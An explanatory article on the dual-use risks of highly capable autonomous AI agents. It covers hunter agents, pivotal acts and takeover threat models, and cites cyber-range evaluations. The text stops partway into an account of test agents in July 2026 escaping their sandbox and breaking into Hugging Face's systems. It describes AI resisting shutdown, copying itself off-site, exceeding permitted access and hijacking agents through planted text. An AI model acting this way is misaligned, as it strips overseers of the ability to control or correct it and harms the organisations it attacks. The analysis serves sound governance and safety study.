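# Dual-use risks of highly capable autonomous AI systems and restrictions on who may build them

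## Agents, dual use and the few who can build them

Artificial intelligence (AI) agents are computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. They can write software and find faults in it, so they are useful both for ordinary work and for attacking or defending computer systems. People who expect some agents to escape human control, or to serve criminals and hostile states, therefore have a reason to want other agents strong enough to stop them. An agent that strong could also attack a company, a government or the public, so there is a dispute about who should be allowed to build the strongest systems, and whether anyone should. The dispute is part of AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI, and borrows much of its vocabulary from arms control and computer security.

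An agent is built around an AI model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text, images and code and stores them as numbers called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, or "scaffolding", that gives it a memory, a browser and the use of a computer. The agent then works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, reading the result and planning the next. A chatbot asked about a broken dishwasher will name the likely part, while an agent can look up the part number, compare sellers, fill in the order form and pay.

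*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, treats autonomy as the degree to which a system can act without direct human instruction at each step. A shopping agent that stops for approval before it pays has less autonomy than one that pays without asking. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. An agent that orders the wrong part is only faulty. It would be rogue if it kept placing orders after its owner had cancelled the job, running on a rented server that the owner did not know about and could not shut off.

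A capability is dual-use when it serves both protective or civilian ends and harmful ones. A locksmith's skill, for example, can help a family that has lost its keys or a burglar. In software the two uses overlap almost completely, because an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that a system finds for a defender to repair. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) describe advanced AI as neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, and argue that whether a system does more to harm or to protect depends on how people develop, deploy and control it.

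The offence–defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. Corsi and his co-authors think that AI often favours the attacker, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything at once. They argue this from cybersecurity and cases such as faked video, without measuring it, and they grant that the balance differs from field to field and that its overall direction remains in dispute. Defenders also have advantages, such as being able to run an agent over their software before anyone else sees it. But the inconsistency of current models may also favour attackers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a model may solve a hard problem once and fail on a closely related one the next time. An attacker can often try again after such a failure, whereas a defender may not get a second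 chance.

### Three dangers in one agent

Suppose a security company builds an agent called Warden to protect hospitals against hostile agents. When an intruding agent turns up in a hospital's network, Warden traces it to the servers it runs on, finds a flaw in them, breaks in and shuts the intruder down before it can copy itself elsewhere. Few people would object, though the owner of the servers might.

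Now suppose a criminal gang steals a copy of Warden and uses it to attack the hospital. The agent functions correctly as it breaks in, disables the hospital's defences and gives the gang the patient records. This is misuse, which is harm that an AI system does by carrying out what a malicious person wants.

Loss of control can occur without anyone stealing the system. Warden's instructions tell it to stop anything that would disable the hospital's protection. When the technicians try to switch it off for an update, it treats the attempt as an attack, locks their accounts and installs copies of itself on machines outside the hospital. Nobody asked it to do this or benefits from it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so if the technicians could still unplug Warden,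 the incident would count as a lesser malfunction.

In the last version, the people who lawfully control Warden, such as the head of the company or of the government that commissioned it, direct it against a rival party, the newspapers and the courts. It shuts down their systems, including their defensive agents. Nobody has stolen Warden, and it has not malfunctioned. The result is a concentration of power, in which a few people or bodies can impose their will on the rest without effective checks.

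The last case needs its own category because its remedies differ, although it could also count as misuse, since the people giving the orders mean harm. Better security on the company's servers would keep Warden from the gang but would not stop the company's own chief executive from misusing it. Better engineering might prevent what happened on the night of the failed update, but it would also give a would-be autocrat a more obedient tool. Allowing only a few organisations to build agents like Warden reduces the number of places from which one could be stolen or escape, while leaving those few with agents that nobody else can match.

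Experts weigh the dangers differently, largely because they disagree about what sort of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. The first regards AI as overhyped and worries mostly about fraud, wasted investment and systems that do not work. The second calls AI a "normal technology" like electricity or steam, and expects the threat to come from people, including unskilled people who gain new abilities from AI. The third expects systems far more autonomous than today's and worries mainly about loss of control and the concentration of power. Misuse is the least disputed danger, since AI companies' own security analyses already indicate, according to Bengio and colleagues, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Their survey treats loss of control as a type of malfunction. It has no section on the owners of AI systems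 seizing power, which is one reason policy discussions that follow the standard lists can overlook that danger.

### Who can build a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Because this is a total rather than a rate, a small cluster of chips running for a year can use as much as a large one running for a month. Specialists count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10^26. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and data centres, the first model in its records to pass that mark was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

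Chips are the most visible reason so few can build these systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. The data centres that house them draw power on the scale of a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order at the top is uncertain, since another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts.

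These sites cost tens of billions of dollars. On 28 October Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the cost of Abilene at $23.4 billion for computing capacity equal to 764,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projected $31.2 billion for the site at its full 824 megawatts. Developers do not always own the data centers they use. Oracle owns Abilene, and Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to a competitor. A government that wanted to limit who trains models could therefore approach the data centers' owners as well as the developers.

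The cost of a model depends on what is counted. Bengio and colleagues say that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The commentator Dror Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds the same order of magnitude for the most expensive single training run, roughly ten times the cost of the run behind GPT-4 in 2023. But a single run is a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went into the final runs of models that it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The ratio may differ at other companies and in other years. Spending has since risen sharply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion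 for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. These figures may include chips used to answer customers' requests as well as those used for training.

Expertise is the remaining barrier. In a 2024 study of what frontier models cost to develop, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the total to research staff, 47 to 67 per cent to hardware and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy. Much of what the staff produce is knowledge of which experiments fail, and that knowledge leaks. Epoch reasons that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. Developers who are behind can also catch up through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, though this cannot by itself advance the frontier.

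Judged by the largest data centres, there are five frontier developers, all American: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Microsoft, which owns a site that was once the largest, might be a sixth. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train strong models with much less money and computing power. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. American export controls on advanced chips partly explain the gap. A looser test is whether a company published or updated a safety framework for frontier models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that did, though publishing a framework does not put a company at the frontier.

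Few organisations can keep up with the frontier of AI development. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But many models soon reach any fixed level of training compute. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about restricting AI often conflate four questions: who may train a model, who may release it, who may use it, and whether anyone may build it at all. As a rough comparison, a country can license one firm to make explosives, another to sell them and a quarry to set them off. Such licensing is different from a treaty that bans everyone from making chemical weapons.

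Rules on training apply before a dangerous model exists. They would require a developer to hold a licence before it trains a covered model, and because training needs so many chips, a regulator can monitor the chips. Rules on release apply once the model is finished and the developer must choose how to let others use it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. BLOOM, for example, is a language model whose weights and code are both on the internet, so a student can download it, run it on the university's machines and retrain it for another purpose without asking anyone.

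A developer may also do neither and use the model only inside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about such use. A rule that applies only from release does not cover it. In the Warden example, the owner can use the agent against the courts without releasing it.

Rules on use govern what people may do with a model and which people may do it. Britain relied on these alone for some years. A government paper of July 2022 proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how the arrival of ChatGPT a few months later raised doubts about whether that was enough, and argues for a regulator for the most advanced AI development. One practical rule on use is selective access, which lets vetted people, such as hospital security staff, use capabilities that the public may not.

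The question of whether anyone at all may build a system covers careful developers as well as reckless ones, and governments as well as companies. Someone who favours strict licences can still answer yes. Evidence for one kind of rule does not necessarily support another. If criminals misuse a public chatbot, that is a reason to limit who uses it or how its maker releases it, but it is weak evidence about who should be allowed to train the next one. If no one knows how to keep an agent like Warden under control, licensing only the five richest companies does not help much, because they do not know either.

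Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, copies end up on machines the developer doesn't know about. A government can still punish harmful use of the model, but it can no longer decide in advance who has it.

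## Why an agent that can defeat other agents can also do large-scale harm

Someone who wants nothing more than protection from rogue AI may still end up building something dangerous. The reasoning has four steps.

1. An agent that resists shutdown will lose only to an opponent that can enter the systems it holds, plan against it as it reacts, and keep working while it interferes.
2. These abilities also work on other targets.
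3. Most companies and public bodies are easier targets than a strong agent.
4. An agent that can defeat strong agents can therefore harm companies and public bodies, and can do so on a large scale, since its owner can run many copies at once.

Warden, the imaginary hospital guard, had to find a flaw in a server it had never seen, keep its access while the intruder changed the passwords, and predict where the intruder would copy itself next, all to force the intruder out of hiding. Warden could use the same skills to break into a city council's payroll system, which has the same kind of flaws and is easier to attack because nobody is changing its passwords every few seconds.

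The argument concludes only that an agent able to defeat other agents could do large-scale harm. Evidence that such an agent had never caused harm would not refute the argument, but a good reason to reject one of its premises would.

### What a hunter would need

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines how the United States could respond to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the country could take alone and at short notice. Two are shutting down the global internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to create an electromagnetic pulse that might wreck the electronics the rogue AI runs on. He doubts that either would work well enough to justify the damage. The third is to fight the rogue AI with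 AI tools, meaning narrow models with little or no freedom to act on their own.

One such tool is "digital vermin", whose copies would break into computers and fill them with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. Vermeer takes the idea from his colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that evolve inside a simulation and then escape into real computers. In Vermeer's version, someone releases them on purpose. Criminals already do something similar when they plant hidden programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

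The vermin would have to break into new systems, stay there, and rewrite themselves to suit unfamiliar machines and evade the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it, and because cleanup might have to wait in an emergency of this size. Without the switch, the defenders would have released a program that copies itself, changes itself and is under nobody's control, much like the rogue AI it was meant to fight. Much simpler programs, such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, seem to have spread more widely than their creators expected.

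Vermeer's other tool, hunter/killer AI, would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He sets three minimum requirements for it. It must be able to break into new systems, persist there and run its own programs. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has plenty of computing power. It must also stay under human control or be effectively aligned with people, meaning it reliably pursues what they want.

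He assumes the first requirement is achievable because the rogue AI in his scenario presumably has the same ability already. He is less sure that any system could meet the other two together. A hunter as unsupervised as the rogue AI might beat it, but nobody would have reliable control over the hunter. Developers could add a second AI as a guardrail, but this might slow or restrict the hunter so much that it loses.

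Suppose the rogue AI copies itself to six new servers an hour, and Warden may enter a server only after a technician has spent fifteen minutes checking the request. Warden can then clear at most four servers an hour, so it falls at least two further behind every hour, even if it wins every fight. Removing this check would let Warden catch up, but no one would then be able to stop it from entering the wrong server.

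Vermeer thinks a restrained hunter could still win. The rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome the defences of each, while the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. If capability depends in practice on computing power, this advantage might outweigh the restraints. In the example, adding a second technician puts Warden ahead, at eight servers an hour against six, and a fast and trustworthy checking program might do the same. But more resources help only with restraints that slow the hunter down. Extra chips would not get Warden around a rule against entering servers in certain countries or rewriting its own code.

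The value of extra chips also depends on the kind of contest. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay about war between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most mental work, distinguishes contests that favour the cleverer side from those that favour the side with more resources. In its example, two AI systems command drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and the question is how many more drones the first would need to fight on equal terms. If it would need only a few more, a hunter with a data centre has a good chance against a cleverer rogue AI, but if no realistic number would be enough, the data centre would help little. It is unknown where fights between agents inside computer networks would fall on this scale.

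Vermeer concludes that AI tools are more likely to work than his other two options, though he calls them highly speculative and warns that the hunter could become a problem of its own. He reasons about hypothetical systems and ran no tests. But his paper supports the first premise fairly directly, because he lists the ability to break into other people's systems first among the requirements for both tools. It also suggests a danger beyond theft or bad owners. If a hunter can't be both strong and controllable, a government desperate enough to need one would have to release one it might not be able to stop.

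### Good AI against bad AI

The idea of setting AI against AI is older than Vermeer's paper, and Yann LeCun drew a much more optimistic conclusion from it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that the best protection was to make AI as open as possible, so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind. When the interviewer asked about someone who wants to dominate others and builds that goal into an AI system, LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter systems taking down the badly behaved ones, as police forces and armies do with people.

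The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force but would not have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that in the United States anyone can buy a gun, even though the police have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country. This isn't very reassuring, and he went on to call guns a much bigger danger to North Americans' lives than AI. His reply also doesn't explain how the good side stays ahead when everyone can download the same system. LeCun's best answer is probably that there are more decent people and they have more machines. That may be true, but it helps only if the contest favours the side with more resources.

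LeCun also expects AI systems to be subservient to people, because people set their goals. If he is right, most of the risk of losing control goes away, but the risks of misuse and concentration of power remain. A subservient defensive agent would attack any system its owner calls a bad AI, which could be a competitor's. People who favor the police comparison sometimes add that defensive agents would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, not humans. That rule would limit where the agents may use their skills, but the skills would work just as well outside that jurisdiction.

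Others doubt that well-behaved AI systems would win. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects them to fail in many scenarios because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust them enough, and their responsible owners would be reluctant to use them aggressively. Also, if causing damage takes a less capable system than preventing it, careless developers will build systems that can cause damage before careful developers build ones that can prevent it.

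A defensive agent might fail at its job for these reasons and still be dangerous. An agent too weak or too hesitant to stop a well-defended rogue AI could still easily compromise the council's payroll system.

### The pivotal act

If the good side might lose the fight, it could try to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the first people to have an AGI they can direct must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large step that stops everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example, in a passage quoted in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors used to train AI models. He uses the example to show how much power the task would take and has not offered it as a worked-out plan.

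Yudkowsky accepts a strong form of the dual-use argument. He writes that a system able to destroy the world's GPUs would also be powerful enough to build nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and would have its developers' permission to do so. The developers would be working at a dangerous level of capability in a dangerous field. He thinks many proposals for making AI safe fail because they would work only on a system too weak to destroy the GPUs.

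The essay argues that a pivotal act would be necessary only if conflict between powerful AI systems depended on a technology that favours either the attacker or the cleverer side, and that people could develop cheaply or quietly. Governments can enforce a ban on something expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons, for example, strongly favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated development process, and only about nine states have them. If the conditions did not hold, many fairly well-behaved systems could defend against even the strongest one, as long as it was not too far ahead of the rest and the systems did not collude with each other. The essay predicts that the conditions will hold and concludes that something like a pivotal act is necessary, whether one group or a coalition of states carries it out.

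Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that merely intending such an act does harm. He agreed with its advocates that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects are allowed to continue, one will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first group to build a safe system should therefore shut the others down by force. He argued that a company would probably develop other startling capabilities on its way to AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

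In Critch's view, a company's plan to use force would damage the company long before it was carried out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and neighbouring institutions would stop trusting it. As the staff grew, colleagues would begin to suspect each other of wavering. Some would leave for competitors and tell them about the plan, making them fear for their property and even their physical safety. Frightened competitors take more risks to get ahead. The company would also hurry, to strike before anyone could stop it or prepare a defence.

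Critch wanted humanity to have emergency tools for disabling hardware, such as non-nuclear pulse weapons, in case an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country built one unsafely. But he did not want AI developers to prepare these tools.

Several readers thought Critch's alternative unrealistic. One brought up gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Governments have seen frightening demonstrations of it and have not jointly banned it, so he doubted that demonstrations of AI would move them. Yudkowsky made the same comparison and told Critch to get that research banned first, since that would be easier. The first reader also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. He thought acting alone was several orders of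 magnitude more likely to succeed. About a year later, he granted that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities and that he should lose some credit for his prediction. Another reader argued that companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter.

The demand for a comparison is fair, but "several orders of magnitude" is a guess with no calculation behind it. Another reader raised a serious problem for the pivotal act by asking what the successful team is supposed to do after it has melted the GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the team would need an AI system able to defeat the world's armies, and would probably have to become the government or bring the existing ones under its influence. A pivotal act of this sort would therefore concentrate power,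 whatever the team's motives.

Critch's point about fear also applies to far more modest projects. A competitor who learns of an agent that can pursue intruders across the world's servers cannot tell whether its owner means to hunt rogue AI or attack the competitor, because the agent would look the same in both cases. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations make the other side less safe, so the other side prepares as well.

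### Guarding one's own machines

Vermeer's hunter, LeCun's good AI and the pivotal act are all meant for use against dangerous systems running on machines the defender doesn't own. The first premise is much weaker when the defender owns the machines.

A hospital can do much to keep out a hostile agent without attacking anything. It can patch flaws in its software before someone exploits them, and pay for formal verification of its most critical programs, which proves mathematically that the code meets its specification. It can also keep the computers that run its ventilators off any network connected to the outside world. If an agent gets in anyway, technicians can pull out the cable, switch off the server, wipe the disks and restore everything from a backup. They do not need to hack these machines because they already control them. A company that runs a data centre can also cut the power,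 and even a very clever agent running there can do little about it.

Vermeer deliberately left local measures, such as segmenting networks and cutting power to data centres, out of his paper. His doubt about combining strength with control therefore applies to an agent that pursues other agents across the world's networks, and has little bearing on one that defends only its operator's own systems.

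Guards have weaknesses of their own. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory describes some of them in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, his reply to a RAND paper which argues that practical safeguards could hold even against a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He notes that the Stuxnet worm got past an "air gap" (the absence of any network connection), and that an attacker can get round cryptography by manipulating the people who hold the passwords. To counter manipulation, the RAND paper proposes making the attacker persuade several people in turn. If it had a one in ten chance of persuading each guard, it would have a one in a thousand chance of getting past three. Barten hopes this would work but isn't convinced. The calculation is valid only if the guards decide independently, and a forged order that fools one of them may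 well fool the others.

He also worries about the time and scale of hardening. The repeated security checks proposed in the RAND paper could take years, and an AI system could turn a huge range of equipment against people, from self-driving cars to water supplies. Even so, he thinks hardening is worth attempting because it would protect against anyone's AI. A hospital with sound defences, for example, would be safer from a rogue AI and from AI used by a gang or a company trying to seize power.

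Patching has a different drawback, because an agent that finds a flaw in one hospital's software has found it in every hospital that runs the same program. Such an agent is still less dangerous than a hunter, since it does not have to hide on a hostile machine, outwit an opponent, or write an attack that exploits the flaw it reports. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the agent would find those things, which has to be measured.

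A few owners cannot switch everything off. A grid operator has to keep supplying cities, and no one can unplug a satellite in orbit. If a rogue AI locked the staff out of such a system, they might well want an agent that could break back in. Manual controls and spare equipment would make this situation rarer, though probably not impossible.

### Pursuit across other people's machines

Once a rogue AI has escaped its owner's computers, it runs on machines it has taken over or rented, most of which probably belong to ordinary companies. An agent hunting it without those companies' help has to break into their systems. The second premise therefore needs little argument, because an agent that can hunt this way can already attack ordinary companies.

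A developer could try to narrow the tool by building a hunter that looks only for traces of one particular rogue model, as antivirus software looks for known viruses. That would limit what the hunter deletes but not which systems it can break into, and a thief could try to remove the search component and keep the rest. An agent that can defeat others only by deceiving them would be a better exception to this section's claim. It might plant text on a web page that hijacks any AI model that reads it. An agent with only this skill could do little to a payroll program, but it could do a lot of damage to a company that had handed its payroll to an AI agent.

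The third premise holds only when the opponent is strong. An agent just good enough to defeat a clumsy rogue AI on one unprotected server poses little threat to a bank, which is harder to attack. Defeating a more capable rogue AI takes more skill, and that skill makes the agent more dangerous to everyone else.

Breaking into systems also doesn't guarantee large-scale harm. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of the strategic results people expected. He thinks the main limit so far has been the supply of human experts, and he expects AI to ease it. A hunter built to Vermeer's requirements would greatly ease it, since its owner could run thousands of expert attackers. But Sulmeyer names three characteristics that have kept cyberattacks small, and he doesn't expect AI to change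 them all equally. The least certain part of the dual-use argument is the claim that an agent able to break into many systems could also cause a catastrophe.

The argument is therefore strong for agents that forcibly pursue other agents onto machines they have no permission to enter, but much weaker for agents that guard a single owner's systems. A country could have many agents that guard systems without having any that pursue others in this way.

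The more computer owners detect and shut out rogue AIs themselves, the less anyone needs to pursue those AIs by force. A cloud company that learns a rogue AI has rented one of its servers can switch the server off without help from a hunter agent. Force is needed only when the owner can't be found, hasn't noticed the AI, refuses to act or is protected by a foreign government. Some need for force would remain, because a few such cases might be enough to keep a rogue AI running.

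### Lawful defenders and lawless attackers

Those remaining cases are also the ones in which the law restricts defenders. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider defensive agents that do what their owners intend. Those owners must obey the law or face liability, so in practice their agents must obey it too. A rogue AI can manipulate people, spread to any server it can hack, and pay helpers with money from stolen accounts, all without anyone's consent. They suggest that LeCun's good AI may therefore lack permission to stop the bad one.

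Barten and Martin consider which bodies such an agent could belong to. A private security company may defend its clients' servers but has few legal options beyond them. A police force has wider powers, but only within its own country and only after someone has broken a law, so it could do nothing about an AI system that gained power purely by persuasion. An army can act abroad, though other states may see this as an act of war, and it normally may not act against its own citizens. A security service can work in secret at home and abroad, but risks the same escalation if it is discovered. An agent could also take over functions of the state itself, as a close adviser to the chief executive, and do whatever the constitution allows. In general, the more freedom a body has to pursue other agents, the more harm its own agent could do to the public.

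A defender may also lack the consent of the owner whose machine it needs to enter. The owner may not believe that their system is a threat, or may want it to take over, believing it would run the world better than people do. When an operation crosses borders, the defender must also find out whom it is dealing with. In an exercise on RAND's *Infinite Potential* platform, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. This work takes time, and the attackers can keep acting while it is under way.

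The law also gives defenders advantages, which may include money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A court can order a cloud company to grant access that a rogue AI would have to gain by breaking in. Waiting an afternoon for a warrant does little harm if the rogue AI needs weeks to establish itself, but could be fatal if it needs an hour. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side would win. Their work is legal and strategic reasoning with no experiments behind it, and Barten told readers that AI had helped to write parts of it.

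Governments could relax the rules for defensive agents, but Barten and Martin warn that the relaxed rules could become a threat. The delays that slow a defensive agent also protect people from whoever controls it. For example, a law that let the agent Warden enter any server on suspicion would also let its owner enter a newspaper's servers.

### When one victory is enough

Even a fast defender with every permission could lose. Security planners usually rely on several imperfect layers of protection, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese because each layer covers the holes in the next. If an attacker has a one in five chance of getting through each of four independent layers, its chance of getting through all four is one in 625.

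Layered defence works only when the attacker has to pass every layer. Barten and Martin point out that attackers can choose between domains, such as hacking, biological weapons and the manipulation of people. If an attacker can win in one domain, and that is enough for a takeover, the defender loses even after succeeding in all the others. They call this the "single domain theorem". In their hypothetical case, an AI system escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey.

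The more domains an attacker can try, the more likely it is to get through in at least one. Suppose that there are ten domains and that the defence in each is 90 per cent reliable. An attacker that can try them all has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, of getting through somewhere. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can continue after a failure, whereas a real attacker might be detected and stopped at its first attempt.

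The theorem's logic is hard to dispute because it is close to true by definition, but people can dispute whether any one domain is sufficient. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that it probably is, since an aggressor can pick the front where attack is easiest while the defender has to hold every front. A reader replied that, by this reasoning, Russia should have crushed Ukraine because it could choose among many ways to attack, yet it did not. German submarines had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the First World War, and Germany still lost. The author answers that most aggressors want to conquer or take things rather than annihilate their opponents, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if it wanted to. The author also suspects that history is misleading here because very one-sided conflicts either don't happen or end too quickly for anyone to remember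 them. Two wars are too few to settle the question, and the author admits to being unsure.

How long defences would help is also disputed. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, thinks measures like theirs could make the world safer for months or years while AI systems are roughly as capable as people. He does not expect them to work against systems that can innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level.

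The single-domain claim, that a rogue AI could take over by being unbeatable in one domain, raises two problems for anyone thinking of building a hunter. A hunter that wins every fight inside computer networks can do nothing about a pathogen that a rogue AI has already persuaded a laboratory to make. The hunter would also make its owner unbeatable in one domain, which, by the same claim, is enough for the owner to take over.

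## What agents have done to defended systems

The dual-use argument is about agents strong enough to defeat other agents, but most of the available evidence is about what agents do to ordinary computer networks. Some of that evidence comes from simulated networks that researchers built as targets, and some comes from two incidents in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

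### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a practice network that people can attack without harming anyone. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

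AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, since luck alone could produce a gap between three and six successes.

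These targets were easy in that the attacker began with access to the network, nobody was monitoring it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks and estimates the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes, under a tight limit on how much text the model could process. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview was far ahead of that schedule,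 solving all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. But six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its security is much stronger, and it contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, leaving out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

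| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists the test's weaknesses. A mistake in the router's settings let the models get to protected internal services that should have taken more work to reach. The testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't run well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network had no cloud services, which most companies now use. As in AISI's other tests, the models ran without the safeguards in the versions customers use.

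The most important omission for the dual-use argument is that Zero Energy had no security staff or defending agent, only automatic protection on its computers. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also pointed out, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A security team on duty would have a fair chance of noticing an attack that lasted 15 hours, but a hospital that doesn't read its alerts until Monday morning could lose its network over the weekend.

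### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could redact their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mention it.

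The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code known as a flag. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards off to see how much the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agent could install programs from a software store that all the agents shared. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

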